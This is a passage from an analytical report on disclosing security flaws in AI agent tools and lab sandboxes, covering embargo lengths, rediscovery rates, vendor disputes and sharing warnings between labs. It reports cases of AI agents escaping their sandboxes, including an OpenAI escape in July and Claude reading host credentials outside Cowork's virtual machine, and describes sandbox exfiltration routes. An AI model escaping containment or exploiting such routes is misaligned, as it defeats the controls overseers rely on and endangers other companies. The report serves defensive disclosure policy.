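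In the model, the public body shortens the protected period to get this effect, and the vendor sometimes releases its patch on the day the period ends. More time does not always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves with a workaround, the public body can shorten the period further, though users who cannot use one may suffer more attacks.

The model doesn't give a number of days for keeping a flaw secret. That number depends on how much of the loss the vendor bears and how quickly attackers find the flaw. AI is changing the chance of discovery, which, as Mosk observes, theoretical work of this kind treats as a given.

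*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) estimated that vendors were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day once a flaw became public. If an unpatched flaw had a 1% chance of getting a patch each day, publication would raise that to about 2.5% and cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40. The paper combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws. It also found that vendors patched severe flaws faster, and that open-source projects released patches faster than companies with closed code.

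This supports Schneier's claim that publicity prompts vendors to act, and a second dataset gave consistent results. But the records come from the early 2000s, before most software updated itself. The flaws that became public early were also not chosen at random, so they may have differed in ways that affected how fast vendors repaired them. The study measured when patches came out, not when anyone installed them.

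### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

The argument for secrecy weakens as others become more likely to find the same flaw. In 2017, Ablon and Bogart examined more than 200 exploits that a private group had kept secret, and estimated in RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* that outsiders find about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. Lbath and colleagues still cite that figure. In *Taking Stock*, also from 2017, Herr, Schneier and Morris counted duplicate finds among more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including Firefox, Chrome and Android, and estimated a rate of 15% to 20% a year.

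Both may be right about the flaws they studied. People who stockpile exploits have reason to keep the ones that others are unlikely to find. Popular browsers attract many researchers who use similar tools and so often find the same flaws.

If the yearly rate is *r* and the risk stays the same from day to day, a flaw has a chance of 1 − *r* of going a full year without a second finder. The chance that someone finds it within *T* days is

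1 − (1 − *r*)^(*T*/365)

| Embargo | 5.7% a year (Ablon and Bogart) | 20% a year (Herr and colleagues, upper figure) | 50% a year (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| 45 days | 0.7% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| 90 days | 1.4% | 5.4% | 16% |
| 120 days | 1.9% | 7.1% | 20% |

At the lower rate, halving a 90-day embargo prevents someone else from finding the flaw during the embargo in fewer than one case in a hundred, which hardly seems worth rushing a patch. At a rate of 50%, it does so in about one case in thirteen, but nobody has measured a rate that high across many flaws.

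The daily risk of rediscovery is not always steady, although it is convenient to assume so. For Android alone, Herr and colleagues found that others had rediscovered 20% of flaws within 90 days and only slightly more by day 120. The 90-day figure is nearly four times what the formula gives for a yearly rate of 20%. Rediscoveries came in a burst, as one would expect if a new feature or tool sent many people to the same code at once. In such cases, most of the danger comes early in the embargo.

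The second person to find a flaw may be another honest researcher, so these figures overstate the risk of attack. They also understate how many people know about a flaw, because attackers who find one have no reason to report it and so aren't counted.

### What AI has changed so far

AI gives many people the same tool at the same time, so they can find the same flaws. In April 2026 a security analyst named Anand reported a critical flaw in an online shop and learned that ten others had already reported it, all within about six weeks. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes Anand's argument that the 90-day rule relies on outdated assumptions, including that probably no one else has found the flaw and that attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an attack.

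Similar cases have occurred in open-source projects. In October three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, within six weeks, and attackers tried to use it before the embargo ended. Maintainers of the Linux kernel now ask people to treat any bug they found with a language model as already public. Lbath and colleagues, who report both cases, consider how to handle such collisions an open problem. People tend to write about striking examples like these, so they don't establish a new rate. But they make 5.7% a year look too low for any flaw that a current model can find.

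Attackers can also move faster. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview wrote working attacks on browser engines within hours, starting from public patches. GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, developed attacks on six Firefox releases from information that was public when each came out.

Records of real attacks look less alarming. CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities once it has reliable evidence of an attack. Among flaws that reached the catalogue within 90 days of their CVE record, Lbath and colleagues found that the median delay between record and listing was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no sign of getting shorter. Public attack code appeared a median of 5 days after the record in 2026, compared with 1 to 2 days in earlier years.

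Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, has more alarming figures. It found that the average time from a patch to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023. Its estimate for 2025 is minus 7 days, which means that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch. AI can't explain most of this fall, because most of it happened before language models were finding flaws in real software.

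Each year, CISA had listed 24% to 30% of the flaws in its catalogue by the day their records appeared. Any embargo on those flaws had already failed by then.

Repair times haven't changed much either, although the number of published flaws more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. In 2026, Chrome's developers took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix flaws from outside reports, and 16 to 26 days for reports that named an AI system as the finder. The Zero Day Initiative's median for its latest quarter was 148 days, longer than its own deadline, but that figure is based on only 28 cases.

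Mosk compared large American companies that received early access to Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 with Chinese firms, which could not get the model. Relative to the Chinese firms, the American companies more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers used within a month fell by about two thirds. This does not show fewer attacks, because the number of exploited flaws stayed the same while the total grew, but it does suggest that publishing many more flaws, with fixes, gave attackers little extra help.

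The strain is visible when finders send unsolicited reports in bulk. By November, maintainers had fixed 5% of the 3,216 reports that Anthropic had sent them directly, and 25% of another 1,871 that an outside firm had reviewed first. Fix rates were much higher, at 58% to 94%, for carefully selected reports from programmes such as Google's Big Sleep.

Bulk reporting undermines one of Project Zero's main arguments. The team holds that publishing an unfixed flaw does little short-term harm because it happens rarely, and because turning a report into an attack takes skill and time. A finder who applied a strict 90-day deadline to thousands of bulk reports would publish thousands of unfixed flaws, and models can now do much of the work of turning them into attacks. Keeping them all secret is also risky, because at a rediscovery rate of 20% a year, someone else would find about 170 of those 3,216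 flaws within 90 days. A finder can avoid both problems by sending no more reports than the maintainers can handle, or by sending a tested fix with each one.

### When the fix exists and users have not installed it

On August 28, 2026, two days after OpenAI published its report on the July escape, JFrog disclosed another flaw in Artifactory, CVE-2026-82329. It let someone without an account gain administrator rights over a copy with default settings. JFrog released fixed versions the same day and offered a workaround to customers who could not upgrade quickly. It had already protected the copies it hosts in its own cloud.

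Customers who ran Artifactory themselves had very little time to patch. The security company watchTowr had seen attackers using the flaw by September 1, according to SOC Prime's *CVE-2026-82329* (2026). CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws the next day, five days after publication, which is within the usual range.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) records that CISA added two older Artifactory flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on September 11. JFrog had disclosed one on July 27 and the other on August 12, with fixes for both. CISA's dates don't show when the attacks began, but by September 11 users had had at least about a month to install the fixes.

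A longer embargo would not have helped these customers, because they could not install a fix before JFrog released it. Holding back the technical details might have gained them a few days at most. Project Zero has seen attackers quickly work out what a patch changed by comparing the patched and unpatched versions of a program, even when the vendor says nothing. A silent fix may therefore leave customers unaware of a flaw that attackers know about.

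People have long been slow to install fixes. In large organisations, a patch for ordinary desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. Verizon found that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025. Automatic updates help somewhat. In one comparison, they reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates. Lbath and colleagues, who collected these results, suspect that the time to install a fix may now be the critical delay.

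### Why one deadline cannot serve hosted, installed and internal systems

A 90-day deadline for a fix, followed by 30 days for installation, fits installed software best, because users still have to install a fix after it is written. A coding agent that updates itself may need less than 30 days for installation, and a package server that a customer has to take offline to update may need more.

*Exposed by Design (2026)* describes a researcher's tests of internet-facing servers that give AI agents access to tools. The researcher put each finding under a 90-day embargo, and 49 of the 68 advisories were still secret. A company whose agents connect to one of these servers can't tell whether it is affected. If it knew, it could easily disconnect the agents for a few weeks. In Arora, Telang and Xu's model, an easy workaround like this is a reason for a shorter embargo.

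For a hosted service, the extra 30 days serve no purpose because the vendor installs the fix itself. A shorter deadline also seems reasonable in most cases, but a repair that changes how the service works can take as long as one that customers install. Google took more than 90 days to change its interface after Carlini and colleagues reported their model-stealing attack.

In a lab's internal systems, the length of the embargo matters less than whether the lab keeps running the flawed system. The rediscovery rates above describe people searching from outside, most of whom can't reach a private sandbox. A model that the lab has told to break into things searches far more persistently. In July, OpenAI's agents found a new way out within about a day of the restart. A rule that gave the lab 90 days to close a known hole would let it run tests for three months with the hole open. A more useful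 rule would require a test to stop within minutes or hours of someone finding a way out.

The supplier of a flawed component still needs time to write a patch. Google gives a vendor seven days when attackers are using a flaw to harm users, but it is unclear whether a lab's own agents count as attackers. If they did, JFrog's deadline for the token flaw would have been July 13, two days before it released the fix. The seven-day deadline seems right once agents have broken into another company's systems, because that is the kind of harm the rule is meant for. The case is weaker if the lab contained the escape, but the lab has still shown that a model can find the flaw, and other companies may be running similar models next to the same software.

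Nobody outside the lab can set a deadline for a flaw in code that the lab wrote for itself. Project Zero can threaten to publish because it has the report. The only outsiders likely to have a report on a private sandbox are contracted testers and embedded evaluators, and their agreements often let the lab redact or delay what they publish. If an agreement doesn't limit the delay, the lab decides when the public learns of the flaw. Google's researchers stopped letting vendors make that decision after more than ten years of waiting for them.

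## Why do vendors dispute flaws in agent tools or fix them without notice?

Vendors sometimes deny that a reported problem is a flaw, and sometimes fix it without telling anyone. In recent disputes over agent tools, vendors could often reasonably argue that they owed the researcher nothing. They had a weaker case for not telling customers, who need a warning regardless of who found the flaw first or what the vendor calls it.

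### What a vendor gains by staying quiet

Buyers can't easily see how secure a product is. A company choosing between two coding agents can compare prices and try both on its own code, but it can't tell which has the better sandbox. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in the used-car market in 1970. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they won't pay extra for good ones, so sellers have less reason to offer them.

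Security advisories are among the few signs of a product's security that buyers see, and they are hard to interpret. A vendor that publishes ten flaws may have a worse product than one that publishes two, or it may look harder and admit more. In the second case, buyers who count advisories will punish the vendor for being more honest.

Software vendors also lose market value when a flaw becomes public. *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (Telang and Wattal, 2007) found an average loss of about 0.6%, which would be $600 million for a company worth $100 billion. The loss was larger for small vendors and those in competitive markets, and when the flaw was severe or had no patch ready when it was announced. Vendors therefore have good reason to finish a patch before a flaw is published, but they would lose even less if it were never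 published.

Telang and Wattal collected flaw announcements from national newspapers and industry sources such as CERT, so the flaws they studied were probably unusually newsworthy. Investors may react less now that tens of thousands of flaws become public every year. A flaw in one cloud service is unlikely to move the share price of a company as large as Amazon.

Some vendors may also worry about lawsuits. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) quotes a warning from legal scholars that a record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence", and suggests that this fear may lead labs to leave reports unanswered. This is a guess about motive, and ignoring a report does little to remove the evidence when the researcher has kept a dated copy.

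Many of the people who report flaws work for companies that sell security products, and these companies benefit from the publicity when a frightening headline names a famous AI tool. Armadin, which reported one of the flaws below, had raised $189.9 million to develop a platform that simulates attacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026).

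### Five disputes and a test for them

Three questions help to separate an argument about credit from one that matters to users:

- Did the vendor promise the boundary in its documentation?
- Must users do anything to protect themselves?
- Could past exposure still matter to them, for example because someone may have copied a password?

A way through a boundary the vendor promised is a flaw, even if the vendor calls it something else. Users need a notice if they must act or may already have lost something, even if the vendor has repaired the product and owes the researcher nothing.

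| Product | Reported | Vendor's answer | Fix | CVE | Notice to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, network sandbox | April 3, 2026 | Duplicate, already fixed | March 31, 2026 | None | None in the release notes |
| Claude Cowork on Windows | March 20, 2026 | Not a security issue | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Claude Cowork on Mac | Before July 23, 2026 | "Informative" | Cloud by default, no direct fix for local use | Only for the Linux flaw involved | None reported |
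| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | September 1, 2025 | Intended functionality | April 15, 2026 | None reported | Changed documentation |
| Vercel Sandbox | Before October 12, 2026 | Needs time to find a fix | None by October 13, 2026 | None reported | None reported |

Three of the five disputes involve Anthropic, perhaps only because many researchers study its tools. Other labs have had similar disputes. In April, for example, OpenAI rejected a report about the Codex sandbox as outside the scope of its bounty.

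### Flaws fixed before anyone reported them

Claude Code has a sandbox that should block connections to any site the user hasn't approved. The researcher Aonan Guan found a flaw that let traffic reach unapproved sites, and reported it through Anthropic's bug bounty program on April 3, 2026. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate. It told SecurityWeek that its security team had already found the flaw, published the fix in the sandbox's open-source code on March 27 and shipped it in Claude Code on March 31 (*Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*).

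This answer is convincing about credit, since anyone can look up the date of a change to open-source code and bounty programs normally pay only the first finder. Guan says the flaw was fixed two versions later than Anthropic says, but that hardly affects who found it first.

It doesn't explain why users weren't told about the flaw. The flaw had been in Claude Code since the sandbox became generally available on October 20, 2025, more than five months earlier. Anthropic assigned no CVE and left the flaw out of its release notes. Users who had relied on the sandbox while an unattended agent had access to passwords or customer data had good reason to check whether anything had leaked. Guan warned that an attacker could steal such data by combining the flaw with hidden instructions to the agent.

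A quiet fix in public code can favour attackers. Anybody who followed the sandbox's repository could have seen the change four days before it reached Claude Code's users, and people looking for flaws to exploit are more likely to read such changes than ordinary customers are. Thailand's national computer emergency team eventually gave users some of the information that Anthropic should have given them. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* advised users to update and noted that the flaw had no CVE and was not mentioned in the release notes.

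Guan also objected to how Anthropic had handled an earlier flaw that another researcher had found in the same sandbox. A setting meant to block all outbound traffic had allowed all of it, until Anthropic released a fix on November 26, 2025. This flaw did get a CVE, but Anthropic assigned it to the software library that runs the sandbox and didn't warn Claude Code's users. Guan pointed out that most of them don't know the library exists.

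Anthropic's choice was defensible as record-keeping, since the faulty code was in the library and the CVE rules favour one identifier for shared code. But Anthropic could also have listed that identifier in Claude Code's release notes.

Anthropic has no general policy of hiding flaws in Claude Code, but its disclosure looks inconsistent. GitLab's public database of security advisories lists one flaw from 2026 with the maximum severity score of 10, and another rated 8.8. Each has a CVE, an advisory from Anthropic and the number of the repaired version. One possible reason for the inconsistency is that when a company's own staff find a flaw, no outside researcher is waiting for an advisory, so nobody makes sure that one appears. A simple remedy is to require the same notice for every flaw in a released version, whoever found it.

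### Attackers who are already on the machine

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office workers. On a user's computer, it runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to be separate from the real one. Armadin reported being able to take full control inside the virtual machine on Windows, escape the isolation layer and remove the network limits. Anthropic replied four days later that the report didn't qualify, because an attacker would already need to be able to run code on the user's computer. Armadin published its findings on July 1.

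This reply is common in computer security and often sound. A malicious program running under a user's account can usually read that user's files already, so it gains little by breaking into Claude's sandbox. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the virtual machine as a way to limit the damage if Claude misbehaves, which is a different purpose from protecting Claude against malware elsewhere on the computer.

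Armadin still has a case. Anthropic had built in a check to let only its own programs send commands to the virtual machine, which suggests that it did want to keep other programs out. The virtual machine could also help attackers hide, because customers' security software can't inspect what happens inside it, as Anthropic acknowledges. Armadin raised the same concern about putting such machines on the computers of non-technical staff.

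These are reasons for Anthropic to strengthen the design and state its limits clearly. They aren't an emergency for most users, who would have a much bigger problem if an attacker were already running programs on their computers. Armadin suggests that organisations that don't need Cowork uninstall the desktop app that contains it.

A second report about Cowork described movement in the opposite direction, out of the virtual machine. On July 23, researchers at Accomplish AI disclosed that Claude could leave the virtual machine on a Mac and read and change files far outside the folder the user had shared, including stored credentials. The escape depended on a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system inside the virtual machine. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, Anthropic closed the report as "informative"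 without issuing a direct fix.

Anthropic's answer to Armadin would not work here, because the agent escaped from the sandbox that was supposed to contain it. Anthropic had also made a clear promise about this boundary. It wrote in its account of Cowork's original design that the user's chosen folder and a settings folder were visible to the virtual machine, and that "nothing else on the host is visible".

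The next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default, which avoids this escape route. People who run it locally must still change several settings to protect themselves, so TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* calls the problem only partially mitigated. Accomplish AI estimates that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed. Some of them may need to replace credentials, so the answer to all three questions is yes.

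The Linux flaw has its own CVE, and Anthropic could fairly say that Linux's maintainers have to repair it. But Anthropic supplies the virtual machine, and few people who use a Mac desktop app would guess that a Linux advisory concerns them. Only the company that builds someone else's software into its product can tell its customers that they are affected.

### Behaviour that the vendor calls intended

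Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter is a cloud service in which AI agents run code. Amazon Web Services (AWS) had described the service's sandbox mode as having "no external access". On September 1, 2025, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust reported that the mode did not fully block outgoing communication, so data could leave the sandbox.

BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) includes a timeline of AWS's response. AWS reproduced the problem within three days. It released a fix on November 1, then withdrew it "due to other factors" and said it was working on a more robust one. On December 23 it decided not to fix the behaviour and instead changed the documentation to promise only "limited external network access".

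A vendor can reasonably decide that a useful feature justifies a small opening in a sandbox. AWS customers wanted the sandbox to reach Amazon's storage service, S3, and AWS says the open channel was there to support that. A fix that cut customers off from their own data might have done more harm than the flaw, which may be why AWS withdrew its first fix. AWS also offered a more restrictive mode to customers willing to configure it.

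But customers can account for such a limit only if they know about it when they choose the product. AWS changed its description after people had relied on the old one, and someone who had read the documentation in September had no particular reason to reread it in January. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that a default role in AWS's starter kit could give the sandbox read access to every S3 storage area in a customer's account. Customers who had used that role needed to check what might have leaked, even after moving to the stricter mode.

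AWS's own grading makes its position harder to accept. A week after it decided not to fix the issue, it rated the issue's severity 7.5 out of 10, which counts as high. AWS later said publicly that its services were "operating as expected".

BeyondTrust published its findings on March 16, 2026, after more than six months of private discussion, and AWS fixed the flaw 30 days later. AWS may already have been working on the fix, but the timing fits older evidence that vendors move faster once a flaw is public. The fix also shows that a repair was possible.

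The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard, launched by Anthropic in 2024, that many products use to connect AI systems to data and tools. The company OX Security called one of its design choices a "critical, systemic vulnerability" that could let attackers run commands on up to 200,000 servers, according to Computing's *Flaw in Anthropic’s MCP putting 200k servers at risk, researchers claim*. That number is an estimate of how many servers are open to attack, not how many have been attacked. Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026) reports that OX raised the issue several times from November 2025. Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol.

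Anthropic answers this way because it treats an MCP tool server on a user's computer like any other software the user might install, and it leaves administrators to decide which servers to allow. In its view, starting programs is part of the connection's purpose, so each developer who builds on MCP has to control who can give the commands.

OX replies that one change to the protocol could have reduced the risk in all the software that depends on it. This is a good argument about efficiency, since one repair by Anthropic would take less work than hundreds by other people. But it doesn't show that Anthropic broke a promise, and changing a widely used standard can break existing products. Still, if developers have to protect their own products, as Anthropic holds, they need a prominent warning.

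Vendors also say that some behaviour is the user's responsibility. Piao and colleagues took the title of their survey from the claim that abuse risks are "often inherent to product features". This argument has some merit, because a user who switches off a protection after a clear warning can hardly call the result a flaw.

Yet a user's permission may mean very little. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. In an internal exercise in February 2026, one of its researchers tricked an employee into giving Claude a harmful instruction that looked like routine work, and Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would work in such a case, because the model had no reason to doubt a request from its own user. A vendor that accepts this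 reasoning shouldn't dismiss a report just because the user clicked "allow".

Anthropic has sometimes followed this reasoning. An outside researcher showed that data could leave Cowork through an address on the approved list. The network filter had worked as configured, so Anthropic could have called the behaviour intended. Instead, it changed the product and later published an account of the case, along with three flaws that had let Claude Code act on a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the project. Such accounts are useful to other developers, but the vendor decides when to publish them, which may be long after a customer could have used the information to check for a leak.

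### A flaw the vendor accepts but can't yet fix

Vercel, a cloud company, rents out sandboxes where developers run code written by AI. Customers list the sites that a sandbox may reach, and Vercel tells them that "everything else is denied by default". In October 2026 the security company AIR reported that an agent could still use an approved server, without its operator's knowledge, to send data elsewhere. In *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026), AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said that Vercel had asked for time because it did not yet know how to fix the problem.

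If Hoffman's account is right, Vercel isn't disputing the flaw. It is harder to say whether AIR should have published before a fix existed. Customers who know about the flaw can keep secrets out of the sandbox or approve fewer sites, but attackers also learn that there is a flaw to look for. AIR had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw, but it couldn't rule this out and believed the flaw had existed for a long time. Smalley gives no date for AIR's first report, so readers can't tell whether Vercel had two weeks or three months to respond.

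Vendors could prevent many disputes by stating in advance which parts of a sandbox are meant to stop attackers, as Vercel had already done in the rules for a bounty challenge with a $1 million reward pool, which ran until September 1. The rules described one inner layer of its sandbox as "a developer-experience feature, not the security boundary". Researchers therefore knew before they started that breaking through this layer alone would earn nothing, and customers could learn not to rely on it. If Anthropic had published a similar statement about which attackers Cowork's virtual machine should stop, its disagreement with Armadin might have been much shorter.

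### When a flaw in a hosted service gets a CVE

A flaw in a hosted service such as AgentCore or Vercel Sandbox can still receive a CVE if it could cause significant harm, or if customers need to act or reassess their risk.

Suppose a hosted sandbox lets one customer read another's files for an hour. The vendor fixes the flaw, and complete logs show that no customer opened another's files. Customers have nothing to do, so a CVE may be unnecessary unless the possible harm was significant. If the same flaw lasts six months and the vendor has no logs, every customer has to consider what might have leaked. The flaw should then get a CVE, even if the vendor has already fixed it.

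AgentCore's flaw seems to meet this standard. From December to April, customers who wanted full isolation had to move to another mode, and those with sensitive data had to reassess their risk. Calling the behaviour intended doesn't obviously change this, because even an insecure default normally counts as a vulnerability.

The vendor often has the first say on flaws in its own products. But once a flaw is public, a researcher can challenge an answer like AWS's by appealing to the next level of the CVE Program, without having to win an argument in the press.

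Some large cloud companies have gone further than the rules require. In 2024 Microsoft and Google Cloud each announced that they would issue CVEs for critical flaws in their cloud services, even when customers didn't need to take any action. A similar promise from AI labs would be welcome, but it would miss many isolation flaws if it covered only critical ones. For example, AWS scored the AgentCore flaw at 7.5, below the usual threshold of 9 for a critical flaw.

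A reasonable objection to publishing everything is that security teams already have far more CVEs than they can read, and records that require no action make the important ones harder to find. The tag for fully hosted services helps, because a company can filter out records with that tag when deciding what to patch and return to them when investigating a leak.

### Confidentiality agreements and self-graded severity

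The public knows about these disputes because the researchers were able to publish. Rich Barton-Cooper of the AI safety research organisation MATS and Adam Gleave, who runs the testing non-profit FAR.AI, argue that people who find jailbreaks often can't publish. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological, chemical and similar weapons, but only to researchers who are accepted into a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers "even resolved" jailbreaks, and OpenAI's covers every prompt, finding and communication. Neither clearly lets a researcher warn another lab whose models have the same weakness.

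The labs have a serious reason for secrecy, since a working jailbreak could help someone build a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that reason. They would keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also let researchers tell governments and other affected labs. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, objects more strongly in their essay, asking why anyone would sign a confidentiality agreement just to tell a company what is wrong with it.

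Their other complaint is that labs themselves grade the reports, often against criteria that outsiders can't see. A jailbreak that one lab puts in its highest category may hardly interest another. Labs like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to grade a successful attack as minor. The essay calls for labs to publish their criteria and allow appeals to an independent expert. A lab could overrule the expert only with approval from its leadership, and would have to include the decision in its published statistics.

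Anthropic has shown that looser terms are possible. It accepts reports from anyone about jailbreaks that get hacking help from Claude Fable 5, without requiring a confidentiality agreement, though it doesn't pay for them. Researchers may tell other vendors, and may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, because Anthropic set up the channel after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model. Terms may also be stricter elsewhere because instructions for a weapon stay dangerous after the jailbreak that produced them stops working. That would justify keeping the instructions secret permanently, but not the fact that someone found a jailbreak.

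All this evidence concerns jailbreak programmes, and it applies unevenly to isolation flaws. Much of it comes from the programmes' terms and the two authors' own experience. For example, Barton-Cooper reported a jailbreak to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, in October 2025 and received only an automatic reply.

The complaint about confidentiality applies less to agent tools that anyone can install, because researchers can test them without joining a private programme. Armadin and Guan both published after Anthropic had closed their reports. The complaint applies more to internal systems, where testers need the lab's permission and usually have to sign an agreement first. Permanent secrecy is also harder to justify for an isolation flaw than for a jailbreak, because after a proper patch, attackers can use the details only against people who haven't updated.

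When vendors grade the severity of their own isolation flaws, the result is easier to check because the usual scoring system, CVSS, is public and anyone can repeat the calculation. In the AgentCore case, the score fell slightly, from 8.1 to 7.5. AWS and BeyondTrust disagreed much more about whether the behaviour was a flaw at all, which no formula can settle. An appeal to an outside expert would be most useful for that kind of dispute, because the expert could compare what the vendor had promised with what the researcher had demonstrated. AWS's original wording, "no external access", would have left little room for argument.

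## Who should be told when competing labs share the same flaw?

When OpenAI reported a flaw in Artifactory to JFrog in July, it told the one company that could repair the product. Any other lab that ran Artifactory had to wait for the fix without knowing about the flaw. A better practice would be to give the supplier the full details and, within a day or two, tell the other labs which product to disconnect or restrict, without explaining the flaw. Existing organisations could handle most of this, but a lab gains little by being the first to share such warnings.

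### Why labs share flaws

Rival labs build their models on much of the same software and hardware. They fetch packages through a few widely used servers, rent machines from the same cloud hosts and run code in containers, which are isolated compartments that share the core of one operating system. Many also use Nvidia's chips and the software Nvidia supplies for them. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to those chips. The flaw let code leave its container and take over the machine it was running on, so it affected anyone who relied on the toolkit to keep customers or models apart.

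Labs can also share a flaw without sharing a product. In November 2025 the security company Oligo reported that several inference engines, the programs that run a finished model and return its answers, handled incoming data in the same unsafe way because developers had copied code from one project to another. The affected engines included ones from Meta and Nvidia and the open-source project vLLM. Fixing one engine did not fix the others. Similarly, if a design choice in a common standard such as the Model Context Protocol is risky, every product that follows the standard has to deal with the risk.

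Labs don't publish full lists of the software in their isolation infrastructure, so a lab that finds a flaw often can't tell which rivals have it too. The supplier of a paid product may know, but nobody has a complete list of who uses a free component that anyone can download.

### What a warning costs the lab that sends it

A lab that warns its rivals reveals which software it uses, and perhaps that its own model escaped its sandbox. Its engineers spend time answering questions, and if the news leaks, people may blame the lab that passed it on. Its rivals benefit from the warning, but they can still say nothing when they find a flaw themselves.

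Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same weakness. Eight of the 12 reporting systems they compared coordinate to some extent with other organisations. But researchers said they often had to fill in several overlapping forms to reach everyone affected, and the forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. If a researcher gives up after the first form, the other companies may never hear of the flaw.

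Each lab seems to benefit more from exchanging warnings regularly than from sending a single one. Suppose five labs find shared flaws equally often and always warn one another. Each lab then receives four warnings for every one it sends, so it benefits overall if the advantage of receiving a warning is more than a quarter of the disadvantage of sending one. A lab that stayed silent would do better still, since it would receive four warnings and send none. But it would struggle to hide its silence for long, because suppliers usually credit the finder in their advisories, and rivals can then ask when the finder first knew about the flaw.

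A lab also has a more selfish reason to warn others, because agents that escape from a rival's sandbox may attack anyone on the internet, including a lab that knew of the flaw and did not warn anyone.

### Five labs and one flawed component

Suppose five labs run the same component, one of them finds a flaw, and the supplier takes 21 days to release a fix. If the finder protects itself at once and tells only the supplier, the other four labs are exposed for a total of 84 lab-days (4 × 21). If the finder sends them a workaround on day 2, their exposure falls to 8 lab-days (4 × 2).

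The warning saves 76 lab-days, but more people now know about the flaw. Suppose each of them has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it before the fix. Suppose also that 1,000 other companies run the component, and that a leak would come, on average, halfway through the remaining 19 days. A leak would then cause an average of 9,500 company-days of exposure.

| Plan | Exposure of the other four labs | Extra people who know | Chance of a leak | Expected cost to other companies |
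|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell only the supplier | 84 lab-days | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Warn ten people at each lab | 8 lab-days | 40 | 3.9% | About 370 company-days |
| Warn two people at each lab | 8 lab-days | 8 | 0.8% | About 76 company-days |

If a day of exposure is equally bad for a lab and for any other company, warning ten people per lab does more harm than good, and warning two does about as much harm as good. A day of exposure is probably much worse for a lab, at least when the lab is running a model that it has told to break into systems. But attackers who have heard about a flaw are more dangerous to an ordinary company than attackers who haven't.

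The finder can improve these odds by disclosing less detail. A thief who saw a notice reading "take this product off any network your test models can reach" would learn where to look, but not how the flaw works. Disconnecting the product that way is also safer than a narrow workaround like OpenAI's in July, which contained its agents for only about a day. For a lab that copied such a partial fix, 8 lab-days would be far too optimistic.

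### How CERT/CC coordinates many parties

Since 1988, CERT/CC has handled flaws that affect many companies. It identifies the vendors that may be affected, contacts them privately, and tries to get them to agree on a publication date. If a vendor doesn't answer, CERT/CC can publish anyway, so no single company can suppress the report.

A coordinator also keeps the number of conversations manageable. If each pair among *n* parties talks separately, they need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 channels, so a supplier and five labs would need 15. They would need only six if they all talked through one coordinator. CERT/CC runs a web platform for this purpose, called VINCE, which lets the vendors in a case read the same report and discuss it together.

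In 2022 Allen Householder of CERT/CC published Vultron, a formal protocol for disclosure cases with several parties. It tracks the report, the embargo and the flaw itself. Longpre and colleagues consider multi-party cases especially relevant to AI because one flaw often affects several models or providers.

| What the parties track | Main states in plain words |
|---|---|
| The report | Received; judged valid or invalid; accepted for work or put off; closed |
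| The embargo | None; proposed; active; under revision; ended |
| The flaw | Does the vendor know? Is a fix ready? Have users installed it? Does the public know? Is attack code public? Has anyone seen attacks? |

The six questions about the flaw have yes-or-no answers, but only 32 of the 64 combinations are possible. A vendor can't have a fix ready for a flaw it doesn't know about, and users can't install a fix that isn't ready, so the first three questions have only four possible combinations of answers. The other three questions have eight.

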